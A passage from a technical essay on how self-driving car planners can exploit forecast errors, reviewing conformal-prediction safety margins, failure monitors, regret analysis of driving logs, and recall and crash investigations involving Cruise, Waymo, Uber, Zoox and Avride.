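Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, adjust the margin continually. At each step, the program checks whether the latest error exceeded the margin and updates the failure rate that it uses to pick the next one:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ × (δ − e_t)

e_t is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower δ_t gives a larger margin. With a target δ of 0.05 and γ at 0.01, each miss lowers δ_t by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so 19 successes balance one miss.

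The guarantee needs no assumption about how others behave, so it survives the planner's influence on them. Over T steps, the average probability of staying within the one-step margin is at least

1 − δ − (δ_0 + γ) / (T × γ)

where δ_0 is the starting value. If δ_0 is also 0.05, the last term is 6/T, and the average is at least 94 per cent after 600 steps. At two steps a second, that takes five minutes.

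But this is an average over the drive and doesn't protect any particular manoeuvre. Starting from 0.05, the program could miss six times in a row before δ_t fell below zero and the margin became unlimited. At two steps a second, six misses take three seconds, long enough for much of a merge.

Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone avoiding a thrown frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each of two failure rates. When the planner could find a plan, the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2 and 100 per cent of runs, and passed closer to it than with two older methods. No plan satisfied the constraints in 16 and 19 per cent of runs, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the best of the older methods. The team attributes the failures to sudden jumps in the margin when γ is too large. The test shows that the margin can follow changing errors, but not whether it can cope with errors caused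 by the planner, because the frisbee does not react to the drone.

### Recalibrating on reactions to the plan

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, argue that adaptive margins take too long to warm up for a robot moving through a crowd. Because the margin and the plan depend on each other, their program works them out iteratively in simulation. It first plans as if the forecasts were exact. It then simulates people reacting to that plan, measures the forecast errors, sets a margin from them and plans again. A penalty for departing from the previous plan helps keep the margin and the plan from oscillating.

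The program stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the plan and margin settle. The robot executes the last plan, but the last simulated crowd reacted to the previous plan, so the guarantee is exact only if the two plans are the same. The guarantee also depends on the simulator, where people follow a rule-based model that steers everyone around each other. A real crowd might give way less readily.

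Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for the change of plan itself. They start with a margin r large enough to be safe and execute the resulting plan many times. From the forecast errors in these runs they compute an ordinary conformal margin q. The new margin must then satisfy

new r ≥ q + β × (size of the change in plan)

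where β limits how far other people's movements can shift for a given change in the car's controls. The change in plan depends in turn on the new margin. If κ limits the overall effect of a change in margin on other people's movements, and q is no larger than r, the smallest safe solution is

new r = (q + κ × r) / (1 + κ)

In a test with simulated quadcopters, the margin r started at 8 m. With q at 1.31 m and κ at 0.6, the new margin was 3.8 m, whereas ordinary recalibration would have cut it to 1.31 m in one step. The margin later settled at about 1 m.

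In every round, the guarantee is that the next plan is safe with a probability of at least 90 per cent, with at least 95 per cent confidence over the random draw of calibration data. Requiring this confidence makes the margin somewhat larger. Out of 1,000 errors, the program uses the 939th smallest, whereas the basic formula would use the 901st.

The team tested several rules on a simulated car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, deliberately using a predictor that ignored this reaction. With the allowance for changes in the plan, the pedestrian stayed within the margin at the target rate of 90 per cent, and the margin settled at about 0.78. With a fixed margin of about 0.54, the rate fell to near zero. With ordinary recalibration, the rate also fell to near zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the margin stabilised. Leaving the margin did not necessarily mean a collision,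 because the pedestrian reacted by moving away from the car.

The quadcopter test is weaker evidence, because all the rules kept the aircraft safe in every run. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and changed their behaviour little. κ was also above the proof of convergence's limit of one third, although the margin did settle.

The method's assumptions would be hard to meet in traffic. The method executes the same plan 1,000 times in the car test and 200 times in the quadcopter test, but a car in traffic encounters each scene only once. The method also needs a reliable β. If a slightly later merge makes the van's driver keep going instead of braking, the van's position a few seconds later changes by many metres. A β large enough to cover this would add many metres to the margin even for a small change of plan.

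*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses similar bounds on reactions for teams of robots. According to its survey of other recent methods, one guarantees coverage only on average over the long run. With another, repeated calibration converges, but coverage is not guaranteed after each update.

### A monitor that compares predicted and observed costs

Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for an alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a detector for a two-armed robot on successful runs, so that it should raise a false alarm in at most a chosen share of normal runs. According to the paper, this guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment, where successive measurements are related and conditions drift. Even when the guarantee holds, it does not limit how many failures the detector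 misses.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor designed to ignore harmless forecast errors. Suppose the predictor expects a nearby car to stay in its lane. If the car turns away instead, the forecast is wrong but the planner's cost falls, so the monitor should not react. It should react only if the car turns into the self-driving car's path, which raises the cost.

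The monitor takes M sampled forecasts that the planner already uses and computes the predicted cost of each. When the forecast time arrives, it computes the actual cost from what the sensors observe. It raises an alarm if the actual cost is at least as high as M − n of the predicted costs. The check takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because it reuses the planner's forecasts.

For this purpose, a failure means that the observed cost falls in the top share p of the predicted distribution. The probability that random sampling causes a false alarm is then at most

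Σ_{i=0}^{n} (M choose i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(M−i)

which is the chance that no more than n of the M samples fall in that top share. With p at 0.05, 59 samples and n at 0, it is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. The corresponding limit on missed failures is one minus this figure, or about 95 per cent, so the theory can't give a useful limit on both at once.

In practice both rates were low. The team ran the monitor on 2,568 stretches of driving in nuPlan, with Trajectron++ as the forecaster, and labelled by eye the ones where a forecast error mattered. The table gives each detector's results at its best threshold. The first column uses the same ranking measure as De Vita and colleagues' test, and guessing would score 50 per cent on it.

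| What triggers the alarm | Correct ranking | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed cost high compared with predictions | 94.6% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Short time to collision | 86.4% | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Collision possible if the other driver tried to cause one | 86.2% | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Observed movement unlikely under the forecast | 69.3% | 45.9% | 24.5% |

Only 3.5 per cent of the stretches contained harmful errors, so the best monitor would catch about 83 of 90 failures but raise about 208 false alarms, making roughly seven in ten alarms false. The team chose the thresholds using the test data. When they instead used the formula to aim for at most 5 per cent missed failures, the monitor missed 13.9 per cent, because the top 5 per cent of predicted costs did not match what people had labelled as failures.

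### Finding the errors that changed the plan

A monitor of this kind depends on the predicted costs being roughly right in normal driving. In *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) applied one to 96 simulated driving scenes, and it flagged every scene. They suspect that the forecaster, trained on real recordings, misjudged the simulated drivers so consistently that every outcome looked abnormal.

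Their own method works on logs after the drive and does not use the predicted costs. Let y be the movements that the other road users really made, â the plan the car executed and R the reward. The regret is

max over a of R(a, y) − R(â, y)

or how much better the car could have done had it known y. A wrong forecast has no regret if the car would have chosen the same plan anyway.

Rewards are hard to compare between scenes, so the team converts them to probabilities. Each possible plan gets a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is the plan's reward, and the regret becomes the difference in probability between the best plan and the executed one. In one scene, the car hit a stopped truck that it had expected to pull away. In another, it swerved aggressively to avoid traffic at a junction. The original regrets were almost the same, at 11.4 for the crash and 11.7 for the swerve, but the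 converted ones were 0.56 and 0.34, so the crash counts as the worse decision.

The 20 scenes with the highest regret overlapped by only 35 per cent with those containing the largest forecast errors. In one scene with a large error, the predictor repeatedly forecast that a distant vehicle would change lanes, but the error made no difference to the car.

Nakamura and colleagues then retrained the predictor on different selections of scenes and let the car drive in 20 other scenes. The table gives the average collision cost.

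| Scenes used for retraining | Collision cost, 3 high-regret scenes | Collision cost, 17 low-regret scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.83 | 0.41 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 7.49 | 0.67 |
| 20 chosen at random | 7.21 | 0.50 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 3.76 | 0.40 |
| All 76 available | 1.18 | 0.49 |

Retraining on the highest-regret scenes reduced the collision cost in the difficult scenes by 65 per cent, about twice the reduction from retraining on randomly chosen scenes. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the test included only three difficult scenes. Retraining on all 76 scenes worked better, so selecting scenes by regret mainly saves training time and data.

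The regret calculation also holds y fixed when it evaluates other plans. Suppose the car waits at the end of its lane because it wrongly expects the van not to make room. In the log, the van drives past. The calculation treats merging into that recorded path as a crash, so it assigns no regret to waiting and does not detect the pessimistic forecast. On-policy data failed to correct the same kind of error in Swamy and colleagues' experiment.

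### After the alarm

An alarm is useful only if the car has a fallback manoeuvre that stays safe without the failed forecast, such as braking gently in its lane or abandoning a lane change. Farid and colleagues describe a common design called shielding, in which engineers compute the states from which a collision is inevitable under some assumption about how other road users behave. When the car comes close to one of these states, the shield overrides the planner and takes evasive action. If engineers assume the worst possible behaviour, the shield intervenes too often. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds its shields during operation, using margins that adapt to recent forecast errors.

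A car also needs a fallback when no plan satisfies the safety margin, which happened in up to 19 per cent of the frisbee runs. Dixit and colleagues suggest adding backup controllers. The response has to be mild enough to use often, because at the rates in the nuPlan test about one stretch of driving in 12 would produce a false alarm, and braking hard each time would be dangerous.

Timing is a harder problem. Before a manoeuvre starts, the monitor has no outcome to compare with the forecast, and in the Wall experiment most scores based on the forecast alone did little better than guessing. Once the manoeuvre is under way, the evidence takes time to appear. Suppose the van is 10 m behind the gap and 5 m/s faster than the car, and the monitor needs one second to detect that the van isn't braking. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m between its side and the line. Moving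 sideways at 1 m/s, it crosses the line before the alarm comes, and the van will reach it one second after the alarm. The car must stop moving sideways before it can return to its lane. Braking would bring the van closer, and accelerating helps only if the road ahead is clear.

A planner can avoid this by checking the fallback before it commits. It could edge towards the line but cross it only if it could still return safely even if the van kept its speed. That check doesn't require a correct forecast of the van's reaction. But in dense traffic, some drivers make room only after a car has started to cross, so a planner that requires a safe return may never change lanes.

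## What is known about vehicles on the road

Nearly all the evidence so far that planners exploit prediction errors comes from simulators. Official records show that wrong forecasts contributed to some crashes on public roads. But the records don't list the plans that the cars considered and rejected, so they don't show whether the planners had exploited those errors.

Most of these records are recall reports. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and for a self-driving car the remedy is usually a software update. The companies write the reports, so the accounts of what went wrong are largely their own.

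### Crashes that followed a wrong forecast

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. The bus had pulled out of a stop ahead of the car, and its rear section then blocked the car's view of the front section. According to Cruise's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the system assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late. Cruise traced the fault to a software release from that January and updated its vehicles two days after the crash.

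On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was in the middle turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo (2024) explained that its system had mispredicted the pickup's movement because of the persistent mismatch between the directions of the tow truck and the pickup. Two cars made this error within minutes of each other, which suggests that it was systematic. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024.

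The most detailed record is of a crash on 18 March 2018, when a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the system's forecasts in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Forecast | Response |
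|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stays still, or drives along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stays still, then rides along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it on the right |
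| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around no longer possible; holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing track of her movement. The plan it made 1.5 seconds before impact was to pass her on the right, which relied on a wrong forecast that she would stand still. She was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path.

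According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of a system that could not correctly classify the woman or predict her path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

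In a less serious crash, in June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's system predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car near the back. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise said the system had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. The police put most of the blame on the other driver. Cruise concluded that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

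### Recalls and investigations since 2025

The clearest recent case is a recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car edged out towards the lane of an empty robotaxi. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would keep going, but the car stopped to let it pass. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox attributed the problem to an "inaccurately confident prediction". It acknowledged that the vehicle may plan its path using that prediction and then be unable to avoid a collision. Zoox updated all 270 vehicles within nine days of the crash.

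This matches the pattern of a confidently wrong predictor, but the error was the opposite of the one in the merging example. The system predicted that the other driver would not give way, and the driver did.

The case of Avride, a start-up that offers rides in Dallas through Uber with a human operator in each car, is closer to the merge. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crash reports, one involving an injury. The agency saw possible signs of "inappropriate assertiveness", according to Insurance Journal's *US Opens Probe Into Start-Up Avride Self-Driving Crashes in Texas* (2026). Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that its system could merge or veer into the next lane without properly yielding to a vehicle there, and might carry out such manoeuvres inaccurately but "with high confidence".

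A planner could behave like this if it relied on a wrong forecast that other drivers would make room, if it failed to detect the other vehicle, or if its scoring rule gave too little weight to safe distances. Avride's report does not mention a wrong forecast. Avride's remedy limits the planner's sideways manoeuvres and blocks lane changes when the system identifies a potential conflict. These limits could help whichever explanation is right, so they don't show what the cause was.

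Several other recent cases seem to have different causes. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could drive into motorway construction zones. Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the zones, wrong priorities between hazards, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In the terms used here, those are errors in the state s or the scoring rule, not in the forecast of another driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) describes Zoox vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near junctions and sometimes stopped in front of oncoming traffic. That description doesn't mention a forecast either.

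The construction-zone problem also shows that completing an update does not prove that the problem is fixed. Waymo had updated all its driverless vehicles by the end of June, but three of them entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

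Waymo announced two more recalls that month. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes one that followed a collision at a junction. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. As with the bus, the system had to act on something it could no longer see, but the published account doesn't make clear whether a forecast was at fault. The NTSB is still investigating another crash, in which a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica in January 2026.

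### Whether the search sought out the errors

In the crashes with a known forecast error, the car followed a plan that looked better than it was. That can happen without much of a search. The Cruise car behind the bus was driving along its lane, and a system that considered only that plan and braking would probably have hit the bus too. The stronger claim about search is that comparing many plans made the car more likely to choose one that the forecast error made look better than it was.

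Crash reports can't settle this, because a crash caused by the planner's search can look exactly like one caused by bad luck. In the earlier blind-spot example, a planner that compares 100 plans hits blind spots far more often than one that picks at random, but the log would show the same predicted cost of 0 and true cost of 100 each time. The hits would differ only in how common such plans were among those the car did not choose.

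An investigator would therefore need four things from the log of each decision:

- every plan that the planner scored, or a random sample of them
- the predicted cost of each, with the forecast behind it
- the number of plans compared and the order in which the search found them
- what the other road users did next

The log would also have to cover ordinary decisions. If investigators look only at crashes, they will find that the predictor was too optimistic, whether or not the search contributed to the error.

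Engineers can use these records to compare chosen merges with rejected ones. Suppose that, over many merges, the chosen plans turn out 0.5 worse than predicted on average, while a random sample of rejected merges would have turned out as predicted. Then the search has favoured merges that the predictor overrated. If both groups are 0.5 worse than predicted, the predictor is too optimistic about merging in general. Engineers could also rerun the planner on the same scenes with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates and check whether the gap between predicted and actual outcomes grows for the chosen plan.

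Investigators can't easily determine how well a plan would have worked if the car never carried it out. The recorded movements of other road users are enough if they would have moved the same way regardless. If they would have reacted, the investigator needs a simulator, but simulated drivers also have faults that a planner can exploit.

Uber gave the NTSB the system's planned and executed actions from the Tempe crash, which is more than the recall reports contain. The published timeline shows that the car planned to steer right, but not which alternatives it scored or how it scored them. The regret measure that Nakamura and colleagues apply to logs would not show whether search played a part either, since it leaves out the predicted scores. Developers may well have records that would, but the public documents described here neither confirm it nor rule it out.

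### What accuracy on recordings leaves out

Average forecast error on recorded drives is a weak test for this problem, because a rare failure barely changes the average. The Cruise left-turn crash was the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. If the forecast had been off by 30 m in that turn and by 1 m in all the others, the one failure would have raised the average error by about a quarter of a millimetre.

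*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) measured how well errors on recordings predict driving performance. The networks it tested turn camera and laser-scanner data into a driving plan. The offline error was the difference between the network's plan and the expert's. In the closed-loop test, the networks drove 36 routes, averaging 1.5 km each, in the CARLA simulator. Their score combined the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The correlation between offline error and driving score was even weaker than earlier studies had found.

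Aich and colleagues give three reasons why offline tests can be a poor measure of driving ability. Recorded drives are almost entirely uneventful, and small errors build up once the car acts on them. Distance from what the expert did is also a crude measure of danger, because a lane change to the left and one to the right can be equally far from the expert's path when only one of them hits a car. They also cite earlier work in which a model without camera input performed competitively on offline tests.

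Their remedy gives more weight to errors where the network is unsure. They run the network several times with dropout, take the variance u of its outputs for each recorded example, and average

u^γ × error

over the examples, where γ sets how much the variance counts. A weighted sum of several such averages correlated over 13 per cent better with driving in CARLA than earlier offline measures did. The gain was larger on a radio-controlled car driven outdoors. The team optimised the weights in that sum, though, so some of the improvement may come from the tuning. The measure would also miss errors about which the network is confident, which include the kind that Zoox reported.

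In Waymo's scaling study, by Baniodeh and colleagues, models drove better as their average error fell. This is compatible with the previous finding, because training one design with more computation can improve both average error and driving, even if average error is a poor guide to which of several different networks will drive best. Neither study tested whether the planner had picked plans because of errors in their forecasts.

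Some newer tests fall between the two kinds. NAVSIM, for instance, plays out the car's plan for a few seconds and checks for collisions, but the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths. It can detect a plan that runs into a recorded vehicle, but not one that wrongly counts on another driver to brake.

### Forecasts inside a driving network

Many newer systems have no separate predictor to test, because a single network turns observations into a plan. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), Jeon, Kim and colleagues looked for forecasts inside three such networks. One had learned by imitating recorded drivers, and another by trial and error in a simulator. The third was SMART, the traffic model that INTERACT and other planners use as a predictor.

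The team used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from the numbers inside a network. Here, the fact was which cell of an 8-by-8 grid a vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. If a probe predicts this better from the network's internal numbers than from its raw input, the network has computed something about the future that isn't readily apparent in the input.

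The networks made forecasts, but often too late. In the runs that ended in a collision, the imitating network's internal signal for the area around the car stayed weak and spread out until the last second, when it became concentrated there. The network trained by trial and error showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that the evidence is more limited. Both networks also drove worse when the researchers removed all other vehicles, which should have made driving easier.

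To find out whether the internal forecasts affect the plan, Jeon and colleagues altered them. Let g be the network's internal numbers for another vehicle, and let w_s be the direction in which the probe would read a chosen position s seconds ahead. The altered version is

g′ = g + α × (average of w_s over the times s)

where α sets the strength of the change. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and a second probe reads the car's own plan from a later layer. In most trials, the researchers moved the other vehicle's forecast into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In the rest, they replaced a wrong forecast with the correct one.

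The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the network trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for the one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART, or 61% to 64% of cases. So a wrong forecast can lead to a bad plan even in a system without a separate predictor. There is less evidence that correcting a forecast improves the plan, because only 34 of the 181 cases tested this. The probes also read the plan from inside the network, on a grid with cells about 12 m wide, and no car drove the altered plans.

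The experiment supports the idea that forecast errors matter for driving, but it isn't evidence that planners exploit them, because none of the three networks searched through a learned predictor, on the road or in training.

### What limits exposure now

Developers already use several safeguards that would reduce exploitation, though they may not have adopted them for that purpose. Some are rules that can override the planner, however highly it scores a maneuver. The system Waymo described in 2025 includes a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory, and Avride now blocks lane changes when it detects a potential conflict.

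A rule helps against a wrong forecast only if it doesn't depend on the same forecast. In the Cruise left turn, a safety feature called the reflexive planner stopped the car because of the mistaken forecast that the other car would turn right. After the Tempe crash, Uber added a more independent check by leaving on Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber had switched off when its own system was driving.

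Lower speeds also help. Zoox found in simulation that its fault arose only above 40 mph, so it restarted driverless service first in areas with lower maximum speeds. Uber cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's system allowed in an emergency, needs about 29 m to stop from 45 mph but 9 m from 25 mph, which leaves much more time to detect a wrong forecast.

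Frequent replanning lets a car drop a bad plan once evidence against it appears, as happened in some of the simulated tasks, but it was not enough in the Uber and Cruise cases. The Uber system updated its forecasts continually for more than five seconds, but repeatedly discarded the history that would have corrected them. The Cruise system had new observations of the bus's rear section slowing down, but the assumed movement of the hidden front section overrode them.

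Simple forecasts, such as the constant-speed ones in several strong nuPlan planners, can be safer in such cases. A constant-speed forecast for the back of the bus would have used the speed the sensors had just measured, and would have slowed as the bus did. In the left turn, it would probably have predicted that the other car would go straight, as it did. Such a forecast also contains no imagined reactions for the search to exploit. But recall reports are a biased sample, because they record crashes in which an elaborate forecast failed and omit the far more numerous occasions when one may have prevented a crash by anticipating a turn or a stop.

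The overall crash figures give a rough upper limit on the harm so far. Potter reports that Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers over the distance its cars have driven without a human at the wheel. If the comparison is sound, exploitation and all other causes together lead to far fewer injuries than human error does on comparable roads. The figures don't measure what share of the remaining crashes involves exploitation, and they cover only the systems Waymo has used so far.

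### What could increase it

Some of the current protection against exploited prediction errors comes from planners that compare few plans, or that use forecasts in which nobody reacts to the car. Developers have good reason to move away from both, because the car would miss fewer gaps in traffic and get stuck less often. But both changes would also give the planner more errors to exploit, and errors about how others react to the car are the hardest to check against recordings.

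Learned world models could have a larger effect. Waymo, Xiaomi and Baidu already train their driving systems in simulators that are at least partly learned. A policy trained this way has far more chances to find a fault in the simulator than a planner that scores a thousand plans in one scene. Waymo also trains on real driverless trips, which should expose some of these faults, though mostly those that cause visible problems.

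Rare errors cause crashes more often in larger fleets. Cruise's single crash would suggest that a planning error causes one crash in 123,560 left turns. At that rate, a fleet the size of the one in Waymo's June 2026 recall would have a crash of this kind about every 38 hours if each car made 20 such turns a day. One crash is too few for a reliable rate, and Cruise changed its software afterwards. Cars with the same software also share its faults, as the two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup showed. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo vehicles drove into construction zones around San Francisco.

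Moving the search into training would also make exploitation harder to detect. A planner that searches on the road could log the plans it rejected and their predicted scores. A trained policy may output only one plan, while the alternatives and their scores stay on the developer's training computers, if anyone kept them. After a crash, the car's log might then contain a single trajectory and nothing to compare it with. Investigators would need the training records, the version of the world model that scored the plans, and a way to rerun the scene.
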